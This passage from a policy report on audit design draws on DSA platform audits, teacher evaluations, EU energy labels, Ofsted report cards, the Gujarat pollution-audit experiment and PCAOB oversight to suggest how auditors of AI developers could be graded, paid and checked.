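The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. If that evidence could contradict their conclusion, they don't have enough evidence to reach one. Albert suspects they are also worried about liability, because an auditor who gives a clean opinion might face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later finds a breach.

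Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. If confidentiality were the problem, the auditor could still do the work, and the company could remove confidential information from the public version of the report. The platforms did not obstruct the audits either, since EY wrote that Facebook "cooperated fully". FTI Consulting did audit obligations at X that the Commission was investigating.

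Holznagel's case is stronger. Somebody else might always hold contrary evidence, so if this were reason enough to withhold an opinion, auditors could hardly ever give one. They could answer that a formal investigation is a much more specific warning than a general possibility, but such a warning would normally be a reason to look harder. Under the industry's approach, outsiders get no opinion on the obligations that the regulator is most worried about, and they learn from the disclaimer only that there is an investigation, which they already knew.

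An investigation can also take years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and was still investigating the platform's handling of systemic risks two years later. If auditors of AI developers followed this practice, a developer under investigation after a serious incident could go through several audits without an opinion on the safety commitments in question.

### X changes its auditor

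FTI's report on X was the longest of the first round, at 350 pages, and the only one with negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data risks but didn't produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this only as a way to reduce risk, when leaving the posts up could also increase it.

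X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission, which was still investigating, might disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry body's advice and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating.

X therefore went from several negative opinions on single obligations to none, and the opinions it did receive on them were all positive or positive with comments. Its overall opinion was still negative because, as KPMG explains, so many investigations were open. At Facebook and Instagram, the auditor responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. A reader who compared X's overall opinion with Facebook's would therefore learn more about the auditors than about the platforms.

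Albert sees X's change of auditor as an attempt to get rid of an inconvenient one. This is plausible, since AliExpress was the only other service among the original 19 to change auditors. But X could have had other reasons, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. One case can't show whether companies with bad ratings switch more often than others.

Still, the case suggests a kind of auditor shopping that the economic models described earlier don't cover. In those models, a client sees several ratings and hides the worst. X couldn't hide FTI's report, because the law made it public. But it could predict fairly well what BDO would do about the obligations under investigation, because BDO's industry body had already published its advice. A company that chooses its auditor on the basis of such predictions can avoid a bad opinion even if every auditor is honest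 and would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

X's first audit is also hard to interpret on its own. FTI may have been stricter than the other auditors, or, as Holznagel acknowledges, X may have been less compliant than other platforms. A second auditor, BDO, could have helped settle this by examining the same obligations, but it withheld its opinion on the ones that mattered most, so we still don't know which explanation is right.

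### Checking platforms against their own benchmarks

An auditor can give a positive opinion without comparing the platform with an outside standard. The DSA contains many vague terms, such as "timely", "frequently" and "without undue delay", and the platform often decides what they mean in practice.

EY stated in its agreement with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Meta had to define ambiguous terms. According to Holznagel, EY's criteria for Facebook consist of the text of the law and, where available, Meta's own definitions. For example, Facebook defined handling a user's complaint in good time as handling it within 72 hours. It defined posting illegal content "frequently" as doing so seven times in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the region concerned.

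If auditors check each platform against its own promises, a platform can fail despite outperforming one that passes. For example, platform A passes if it promises to answer complaints within 72 hours and takes 60, while platform B fails if it promises 24 hours and takes 30.

The EU's detailed rules for the audits may have encouraged this, because they allow auditors to take the platform's benchmarks into account. Holznagel argues that this can't mean letting the platform decide what the law requires. Auditors who interpreted the law themselves would sometimes disagree, but he sees this as a strength, because comparing several views can help everyone agree on an interpretation. Publishing the benchmarks is still useful, because readers can now see that Facebook allows itself 72 hours, and regulators can object.

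On systemic risk, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, which is closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review. Platforms have to assess systemic risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In at least three first-round audits, according to Albert, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this but didn't say whether the platform should have assessed a particular feature that it had already launched.

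Some of the testing also seems thin. To check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content, EY inspected "a submission". If the same software handles every report, one example may be enough to show that the system can work, but it doesn't show whether the system works for other kinds of content, in other languages or for people without an account.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors used inconsistent methods to check the same obligations. They argue that traditional audit techniques suit systems that change little, such as accounting controls, but may miss problems in algorithms that respond differently to each user.

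Solarova and colleagues also cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on these explanations would be checking one unreliable statement against another. They propose that auditors instead create simulated users and record what the platform shows them.

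EY disclosed this limit in its report on YouTube, stating that it gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. But the grades don't reflect the limit, so anyone who only counts positive opinions will miss it.

### Wikipedia goes from best to worst

In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion. In the second round, it had the highest share of negative opinions, at 23%. Another 42% of its opinions were positive with comments, and 35% were positive.

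A change of auditor can't explain this, because only X and AliExpress among the original 19 changed auditors. Wikipedia may have become less compliant, or its auditor may have become stricter in the second year.

Part of the 23% may come from the way KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and an article can contain several obligations. KPMG applied the article's opinion to every obligation within it. Suppose the law has ten articles with five obligations each, and a platform breaks one obligation in each of two articles. An auditor who grades each obligation will give two negative opinions out of 50, or 4%. If she grades whole articles and each opinion is then applied to all five obligations, ten out of 50 will be negative, or 20%.

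Stripchat's auditor used the same method, and Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive result in the second round. The services at the top and bottom of KPMG's ranking therefore both had auditors who used broader units than most of the others. The ranking may still be right about both services, but the difference in units is a good reason not to compare their percentages directly with everyone else's.

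### The third round

The third round of reports began to appear in late November 2026. Some were still missing on 1 December, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first ones, so it was too early to count all the opinions.

FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument. This result complicates the story of X, because it shows that a company can keep its auditor after a bad opinion without changing the practice the auditor objected to.

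The third round could help show how much audit results depend on benchmarks that platforms set themselves. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their measures with them. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors an outside standard for an obligation that platforms used to define largely for themselves. If auditors apply the guidelines strictly, they could issue more negative opinions on child protection even if platforms have improved.

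The audits also cover more than before. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expected the third round to include a code of conduct on disinformation, for the services that have signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data. It would therefore be fairer to compare the third round with the second by starting with the obligations that didn't change and counting the disclaimers separately.

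## How to choose the grades, the cut-offs and what is published

A regulator who sets up an audit regime has to decide how many grades auditors can give, where the cut-offs lie and whether they move, how findings determine a grade, and what outsiders see. A bad choice on any of these can leave nearly every developer with the same rating, even if the auditors are competent and honest.

### More grades help only if auditors use them

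Moody's, a credit rating agency, used to give bonds letter grades such as Aa and A. In April 1982 (*A Fabricated Ceiling?*, Mora and Aintablian, 2006), it began to divide grades with numbers, so that an A bond became A1, A2 or A3. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) used this change to test whether finer grades gave investors new information. The change made a good test because the borrowers' risk hadn't changed, and Moody's regraded all the bonds at once without announcing it beforehand.

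When the new grade was better than investors expected, the firm's debt rose in value and its shares fell. When it was worse, the opposite happened. The total value of the firm didn't change. Suppose a firm is worth $100 million, split into $60 million of debt and $40 million of shares. If investors learn that the debt is safer than they thought and its value rises to $61 million, the shares must be worth $39 million. So investors learned something about risk from the extra grades, or at least believed they had.

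Extra grades helped less in American schools. *The Widget Effect* (Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) draws on teacher evaluations from districts in four states. More than 99% of tenured teachers were rated satisfactory in districts with two grades, and 94% got one of the top two grades in districts with more. Chicago had four grades and gave the lowest to 0.4% of its teachers. Yet in the districts surveyed most closely, 81% of administrators said their school had a tenured teacher who taught poorly.

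Many states then replaced their pass/fail checklists with longer scales. In *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) gathered results from 24 of these states. In the median state, about 3% of teachers were rated below "proficient", and only two states gave more than 1% of teachers the lowest grade. Kraft and Gilmour also asked evaluators in one large city district (school principals and members of their administrative teams) what they really thought of their teachers.

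| Share of teachers below "proficient" | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluators' own opinion | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| In the evaluators' forecast of their ratings | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the ratings they gave | 6.6% | 6.3% |

These evaluators could give low grades and knew which teachers they would give them to, but they mostly didn't. Interviews with 24 principals help explain why. A low grade obliged the principal to write an improvement plan and make extra visits to the classroom, and 14 of them said they lacked the time. Some didn't want to discourage a beginner or dreaded the conversation. Others feared that a replacement would be worse. One gave a teacher a good grade because the teacher had agreed to leave anyway.

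Evaluators gave teachers "needs improvement" twice as often in mid-year ratings, which had lower stakes, as in end-of-year ratings. Some teachers may have improved in between, but Kraft and Gilmour think the stakes explain most of the difference.

The main difference between the two cases is how hard it was to give a low grade. School evaluators who gave a teacher a low grade took on extra work and had to keep working in the same building as that teacher, while a Moody's analyst who chose A3 over A1 faced neither problem. Moody's was also dividing grades that already contained many bonds, whereas the school reformers hoped that evaluators would start using grades they had always avoided.

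Evaluators did use the new grades at the top of the scale. A speaker in Education Next's *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn’t — Succeeded* counts this as real progress, since the old scales couldn't distinguish a good teacher from an excellent one. But the share of teachers rated above "proficient" ranged from 6% in Georgia to 62% in Tennessee. Tennessee's teachers are surely not ten times as likely to be excellent as Georgia's, so much of that range must reflect local grading habits.

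We should therefore expect auditors of AI developers to use extra grades above the pass mark and avoid extra grades below it, unless someone makes low grades easier to give. More grades also require more precise auditors. If an auditor's score is typically off by ten points, grades five points wide will mostly reflect her errors. A scale may be too long if nobody gets some of its grades, or if a second auditor looking at the same evidence often picks a neighbouring grade.

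### Why fewer grades can tell outsiders more

Merging grades can change which organisations agree to an audit, although it can't add information about the organisations an auditor has examined. *Coarse Grades*, by the economists Harbaugh and Rasmusen, shows that this change in participation can make coarse grades more informative overall.

Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows its own. The money and staff time an audit takes are worth as much to a developer as 40 points of reputation. Outsiders assume that a developer without an audit has the average score of all unaudited developers.

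If the auditor publishes exact scores, only developers with 80 points or more will apply. Those below 80 average 40 points, so a developer with 70 won't apply, because an audit would raise its reputation by only 30 points and cost it the equivalent of 40.

Now suppose the auditor publishes only whether a developer has at least 50 points. Those that pass average 75 points and the rest average 25. A pass is then worth the difference, 50 points, so every developer in the top half applies, including the one with 70.

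Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honours" scheme, in which the auditor publishes exact scores for the best developers and a plain pass for the next best. The last column of the table shows how far outsiders' estimates typically are from the true score (the square root of the average squared error). Without audits, this error would be 29 points.

| What the auditor publishes | Developers that apply | Typical error |
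|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 points and above (20%) | 21 points |
| Pass from 50 points | 50 points and above (50%) | 14 points |
| Pass from 40 points, exact scores from 80 | 40 points and above (60%) | 10 points |

In this example, exact scores work better than a plain pass if the audit costs less than about 31 points, but honours still works better than both. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours.

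The most important assumption is that audits are voluntary. If developers can't refuse an audit, publishing exact scores has no disadvantage. The argument therefore applies to the voluntary White House pledge but not to the Illinois law. Existing environmental labels fit this pattern fairly well. Of 174 voluntary labels in rich countries, only five had exact scores or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory ones did.

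The model also assumes that the auditor measures quality perfectly and wants outsiders to know as much as possible, and that developers can't change their quality. An error about a fairly good developer counts as just as serious as an equally large error about a dangerous one. A regulator who mainly wants to find dangerous developers gets little help from any of the three schemes, because developers with fewer than 40 points never apply.

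### Where to put the cut-off

If the rating is meant to certify a minimum, the cut-off should be where risk becomes unacceptable, even if every developer passes. If it is meant to rank developers, the cut-off should divide them, and one near the middle of the group gives the most information. One pass mark can rarely do both, but a scale with three or more grades can have a fixed minimum at the bottom and more demanding grades above it.

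*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that if a standard is low enough, mentioning a pass looks bad and everyone may keep quiet. When outsiders already know something about an organisation, the weakest organisations with good news have the most reason to boast about it, so boasting can suggest weakness. A regulator who notices that respected developers no longer advertise their passes might therefore ask whether the cut-off is too low. In this model, a harder standard or a finer scale gives organisations a reason to disclose again.

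### Moving the cut-offs as auditees improve

A cut-off that once separated good from bad may stop doing so when everyone improves, as happened with the EU's energy label for household appliances. Just before the label changed in March 2021, over 90% of products were graded A+, A++ or A+++, according to the EU's energy commissioner at the time, quoted by EUbusiness.

The EU then returned to a scale from A to G with stricter cut-offs. A product that used to be A+++ might now be a B or a C. The European Commission has to set each new scale so that it expects no product to be in class A at the start and most models to take at least ten years to get there.

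The forecasts were much more accurate for some products than for others. In the spring of 2021, *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union* found no dishwashers in class A, over 40% of washing machines already in A or B, and most televisions in G. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) finds that 90% of the washing-machine models in its database reached class A within six years of the review. A quarter of electronic displays are in G. Fridges, dishwashers and light sources have largely developed as planned.

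Grades crowded at the bottom are as uninformative as grades crowded at the top, and the same Commission rule produced both. The Commission had to guess how fast each technology would improve. Anyone who sets grades for AI safety practices will have to make a similar guess with much less history to go on.

The washing machines may really have improved, as the label is meant to encourage. But manufacturers mostly declare their own grades. In an EU-funded project, laboratories tested 265 products of other kinds, and 43% had energy performance outside the permitted tolerance. Inspectors had picked products they suspected, so we can't apply that figure to appliances in general, but it is a reason to test some class A machines before concluding that they all deserve the grade.

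The EU also has a rule for when to redraw the scale. According to ProductIP's *Energy Labels*, a new label is due when 30% of the products sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B. The Commission's database counts models rather than sales, so officials usually need other data to know whether sales have reached either threshold. The 2019 revisions took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and later ones have tended to be slower. A similar rule for audit ratings should use numbers that the regulator already collects and set a deadline for the revision.

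Changing a scale also makes old and new grades hard to compare. For four months, suppliers had to provide both the old and new labels with each appliance, and the two were rarely comparable because the test methods had often changed too. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops sell products with the old label for 12 months after the changeover.

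An AI developer could likewise drop from the top grade to the third without doing anything worse than before. Printing the year of the scale beside every grade would help customers understand why. The minimum standard may also have to rise every year to hold the acceptable risk constant, because a more capable model can do more damage and so needs stronger safeguards.

### Grading on a curve

With a forced distribution, the regulator decides in advance what share of auditees will get each grade. This makes saturation impossible, and nobody has to predict how fast auditees will improve.

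Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, does something slightly similar when it grades pupils' achievement. Schools tend to get the middle grade if their disadvantaged pupils do about as well as disadvantaged pupils nationally, according to Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances*. If every school improved by the same amount, the national average would rise too, and many grades might not change. But Ofsted doesn't fix how many schools get each grade, as a forced distribution would.

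Scarce top grades may also make audited developers try harder. Harbaugh and Rasmusen mention a model by Dubey and Geanakoplos in which students who care about status work hardest when they compete for a limited number of good grades.

But spreading out the grades doesn't make them informative. Suppose six developers are audited and two must fail. If all six are sound, two sound developers fail. If five are dangerous, at least three dangerous ones pass. And if their scores are within a few points of each other, small errors by the auditors will decide who fails. A customer who sees only the grades can't tell these situations apart.

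Forced grades don't require publishing confidential details, but they discourage candour. One developer can rise only if another falls, so a developer that discovers a new danger has a reason not to warn its rivals. Developers also have a reason to dispute every finding, however minor.

Audit ratings can keep developers competing without grading them against each other. EU governments that subsidise efficient appliances must aim the subsidies at the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products, or at classes above them. Each appliance is still graded on its own performance, but whether it qualifies for a subsidy depends on the classes other products have reached. A government that buys AI systems could do the same by preferring the highest grade that several developers have reached.

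### Turning findings into a grade

An auditor with a list of findings can average them or base the grade on the worst one. Ofsted recently moved towards the second, stricter method. Under its old "best fit" approach, inspectors chose the grade that best matched the evidence overall. Under "secure fit", a school has to meet every part of a grade's description to receive it. Rigby's *What we learned from four Ofsted report card inspections* describes schools that missed only one requirement for the second-highest grade and got the grade below.

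An overall grade that requires passing every item becomes much harder to earn as items are added, which is why almost every platform fails overall under the EU's Digital Services Act. An average can be too lenient, because nine excellent controls can offset one serious failure, such as letting anyone in the building copy the model.

A reasonable compromise is to let any severe, unrepaired finding limit the grade and to count the minor ones together. The grade then depends heavily on which findings auditors call severe, so the regulator should watch for auditors who describe many findings as almost severe.

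How the auditor groups the requirements also matters, because a single grade can hide differences between them. Ofsted gives one grade for attendance and behaviour. Inspectors at St Leonard's, a primary school in Hastings, found that pupils behaved well but missed too much school, and gave it the second-lowest grade. Chantler-Hicks reports in *Ofsted publishes first school report cards* that the head complained this hid the school's strength in behaviour. A safety audit that gave one grade for both security and incident reporting could mislead readers in the same way.

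### Dropping the overall grade

Until September 2024, Ofsted gave each state school a single overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Scott recalls in *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement* that the suicide of a headteacher, Ruth Perry, prompted reforms. A coroner had found that an inspection contributed to her death.

At first, schools lost their overall grade but kept their grades for separate areas. Those grades were very similar. In 1,218 inspections over three months, 62% of schools got the same grade in all four areas, according to Schools Week's *More schools get positive Ofsted scores after headline grades ditched*.

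In November 2025, Ofsted introduced report cards with more areas and five grades for each. The first results came from volunteer schools, and only 5% of the grades at the first 100 of these schools were "needs attention". The figures in Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) cover 921 full inspections. These are the results for three of the areas.

| Area | Urgent improvement | Needs attention | Expected standard | Strong standard | Exceptional |
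|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 3% | 27% | 53% | 16% | 1% |
| Leadership and governance | 2% | 12% | 61% | 23% | 1% |
| Personal development and well-being | 1% | 5% | 53% | 40% | 2% |

Ofsted's inspectors evidently do give low grades. One likely reason is that, unlike the American principals, they don't have to coach or replace anyone afterwards.

But the report cards are less detailed than they look. Tes' *Revealed* (2026) finds that just 5% of schools have both strengths and weaknesses. If grades in the six areas that apply to every school were independent and occurred at the rates in Ofsted's figures, about 57% of schools would have both, counting any grade above "expected" as a strength and any grade below it as a weakness.

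A school's grades in different areas are unlikely to be fully independent, because a good head teacher tends to improve everything. Inspectors may also let their general impression of a school influence every grade. Either way, parents learn much less from six grades that rise and fall together than they would from six independent ones. A regulator of AI developers should check whether its grades move together before adding more areas to a report.

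Separate grades let a parent whose child has special needs look at inclusion first, and they let researchers see where a pattern comes from. *What you need to know from Ofsted's annual report* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) notes that deprived schools are significantly more likely to be graded down in certain areas. With only an overall grade, researchers would find it harder to ask whether the grades in those areas reflect the school or its intake.

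Removing the overall grade doesn't stop people from making their own. Scott points out that a quick calculation from the separate grades usually shows whether they are favourable overall. A customer or insurer who needs a yes or no will do the same, and different readers may choose different weights without saying so. If a law attaches consequences to the result, somebody has to combine the grades, and it is better to do this by a published rule.

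Grading each area separately can help auditors be candid, because they can criticise one area without condemning the whole organisation. Separate grades also reveal a little more than an overall grade, so thieves as well as customers will notice if a developer gets a low grade for security.

### Publishing the findings

Outsiders could learn more from the findings than from the rating, particularly if the auditor states how severe each finding is and when the developer has to fix it. Suppose two developers both pass with five findings. The first had two severe findings and fixed both within a month. The second had one severe finding that is still open 200 days after the deadline. Most customers would prefer the first developer, even though the two ratings are identical.

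Publishing the dates when problems were found and fixed is useful even when every developer passes, because developers with the same rating can differ in how quickly they fix problems. Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory management grade while its supervisors' findings accumulated, and depositors could have learned a lot from seeing when each finding was made and whether it had been resolved.

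However, published text can turn into boilerplate. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *Alarm over ‘generic’ wording in 12 Ofsted report cards* that Ofsted used the same 71-word passage about next steps in the report cards of 12 of the first 103 schools. Ofsted admitted that the wording was generic and said that schools get a "richer, more comprehensive dialogue" in private. Schools may get that, but parents don't hear it. Dates and severity levels are harder to replace with stock phrases.

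Of the three alternatives, publishing findings harms candour the most. Employees may tell an auditor less if they expect to read it in the news, and auditees will argue over the severity of every finding. The American evaluators gave harsher ratings when less depended on them, so auditors may well soften findings they know the public will see. If severe findings almost disappear in the first year of publication while minor ones become more common, the regulator should have someone reread the evidence.

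Repair dates can mislead too. Clients look prompt if the auditor sets generous deadlines, and a client allowed to close its own findings can mark them closed on time even if the problems remain. The auditor should confirm each repair, and the list should show the original deadline next to any extension.

The details of a fault need to stay confidential mainly until it is fixed. A thief could use a public note that a developer has not yet restricted access to its most capable model. But if the auditor disclosed faults only after they were repaired, those that took longest to fix would stay hidden longest. She can mostly avoid both problems by publishing the severity, the date and the repair deadline immediately and withholding only the description until the repair.

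## How to choose who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

A better scale does little good if the auditor gains by giving high grades. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited organisation chooses its auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again, so she has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator can change who appoints her, who pays her, what her pay depends on and who checks her work. The best evidence on these changes comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

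### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke. The firm then reported to the state's pollution regulator.

As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which was usually less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples,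 so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half of them under the usual rules, and changed four things for the rest, which they chose at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
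- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

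Near the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked some plants audited under the usual rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

Under the usual rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of all readings at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. So the cluster of readings just inside the limit didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to pass, an explanation that scores alone can't rule out.

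The table combines all the water and air pollutants. Its figures follow from the researchers' estimates, so they are approximate.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

We can estimate from these figures how informative a pass was if we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, so that the whole gap consists of violations reported as passes. Under the usual arrangement, 44% of all readings broke the limit, as did 34% of those reported as passes. Under the reformed arrangement, 39% of all readings broke the limit, but only 8% of those reported as passes did. The likelihood ratio of a pass fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Some of the disagreement between auditors and back-checkers was probably honest, because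 pollution varies from day to day.

The reform worked by changing auditors' incentives, not by attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two arrangements and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants.

### Which part of the reform worked?

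Nobody knows how much each of the four parts contributed, because every reformed plant got all four and there were too few plants to test them separately.

The researchers have reasons to think that changes to how auditors are appointed, paid and checked depend on each other. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better work. If someone checks them but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. And if the regulator assigns auditors at random but the fee doesn't cover the cost of the samples, they can't do the job.

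Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helps by itself. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonuses began, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings typically vary) relative to the trend at the other plants. But the bonuses began at every reformed plant at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. Back-checks may also help by themselves. After the engineers started visiting plants under the usual rules as well, audit firms that had just been back-checked reported more accurately at those plants.

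### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

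The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. Counting only passes and failures would have missed most of the improvement. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their electricity or water, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so an honest report put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of these penalties.

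Honest audits of AI developers may similarly change little unless somebody acts on the results.

### How far the experiment applies elsewhere

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the usual arrangement was so bad that almost any independent audit would have looked good beside it. This is a fair warning about the size of the effect, since a similar reform would have less to fix if the auditors of AI developers already do the tests they charge for.

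The reform also didn't reach plants that avoided audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the reform filed no report, much as before. Two years may also be too short to show how people adapt, and Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Gujarat extended part of the package to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can influence the choice. The plant pays a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. Gujarat adopted only some of what the researchers tested, so we can't infer from the experiment how well the statewide version works.

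Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could all take the same samples. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable AI systems, and their organisations specialise. A random draw might send experts on deceptive models to check safeguards against biological weapons. A regulator could avoid this by drawing separately from the qualified auditors for each subject. The regulator could also assign an auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, so that a new auditor doesn't have to learn about the company from scratch every year.

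Back-checks would be harder too. Two engineers can measure the same chimney, but two auditors who interview the same safety team may honestly disagree.

### Why a fixed price isn't enough

Fixing the auditor's fee may not stop leniency if clients can still choose their auditor. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price set by the state, so they can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. It compared cars of the same make, model and age, and allowed for mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars fail, so with each extra garage, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passes.

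That is a small effect, and the researchers didn't assign garages to neighbourhoods at random. But the details suggest that competition for customers caused it. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in older cars, whose results are easier to fake, and almost disappeared for models from 2001 onwards. New garages, which needed customers most, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

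Most of the garages also do repairs, so they had a good reason to please customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than a test fee of $11 or $27. The state ran nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages in 2010, but these evidently didn't remove the pressure to please customers.

An AI auditor who also sells advice is in a similar position. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of evaluators who review controls they helped design. The White House accord doesn't prevent this. Desai notes that it doesn't define who may do an assessment or what independence requires, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules might bring it business,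 but her description of the gap is accurate.

Careful auditors have reason to want rules, because firms that don't do the work properly can undercut them. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market protects them from this. Gujarat's auditors faced the same problem, since a firm that took every sample couldn't match the price of one that faked its samples.

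### Factory and food-safety audits

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

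These are correlations, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. But the results suggest that a regulator should consider which people do the audit as well as which firm employs them. If familiarity makes auditors less critical, replacing the lead auditor every few years might help, even if the firm stays the same. Rotation alone can't do much, though. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and its auditors still filed false readings.

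Two American food-safety audits show how badly a top rating can mislead. In 2008, an auditor paid by the Peanut Corporation of America rated one of its factories "superior", and Kellogg, a customer, relied on the result. Salmonella from the company's products then killed nine people and made more than 700 ill. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants some years earlier and decided not to buy from it.

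In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. Listeria from its melons killed 33 people that year. The auditor noted that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant, but her firm still awarded the top grade. The cut-off for that grade may have been as much to blame as the auditor's incentives.

Neither case proves that "superior" ratings were worthless or that payment by the auditee caused the mistakes. We hear about these two audits because people died. To judge the ratings, we would need to know how many other sites were rated "superior", and whether outbreaks were less common there than at sites with lower ratings.

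### Inspecting the auditors

A regulator can leave the choice of auditor to the company and check the auditor's work instead. American companies listed on a stock exchange choose and pay their auditors, but since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s those auditors have answered to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects some of their audits and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

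| Inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for her opinion | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 46% | 39% |
| Four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |

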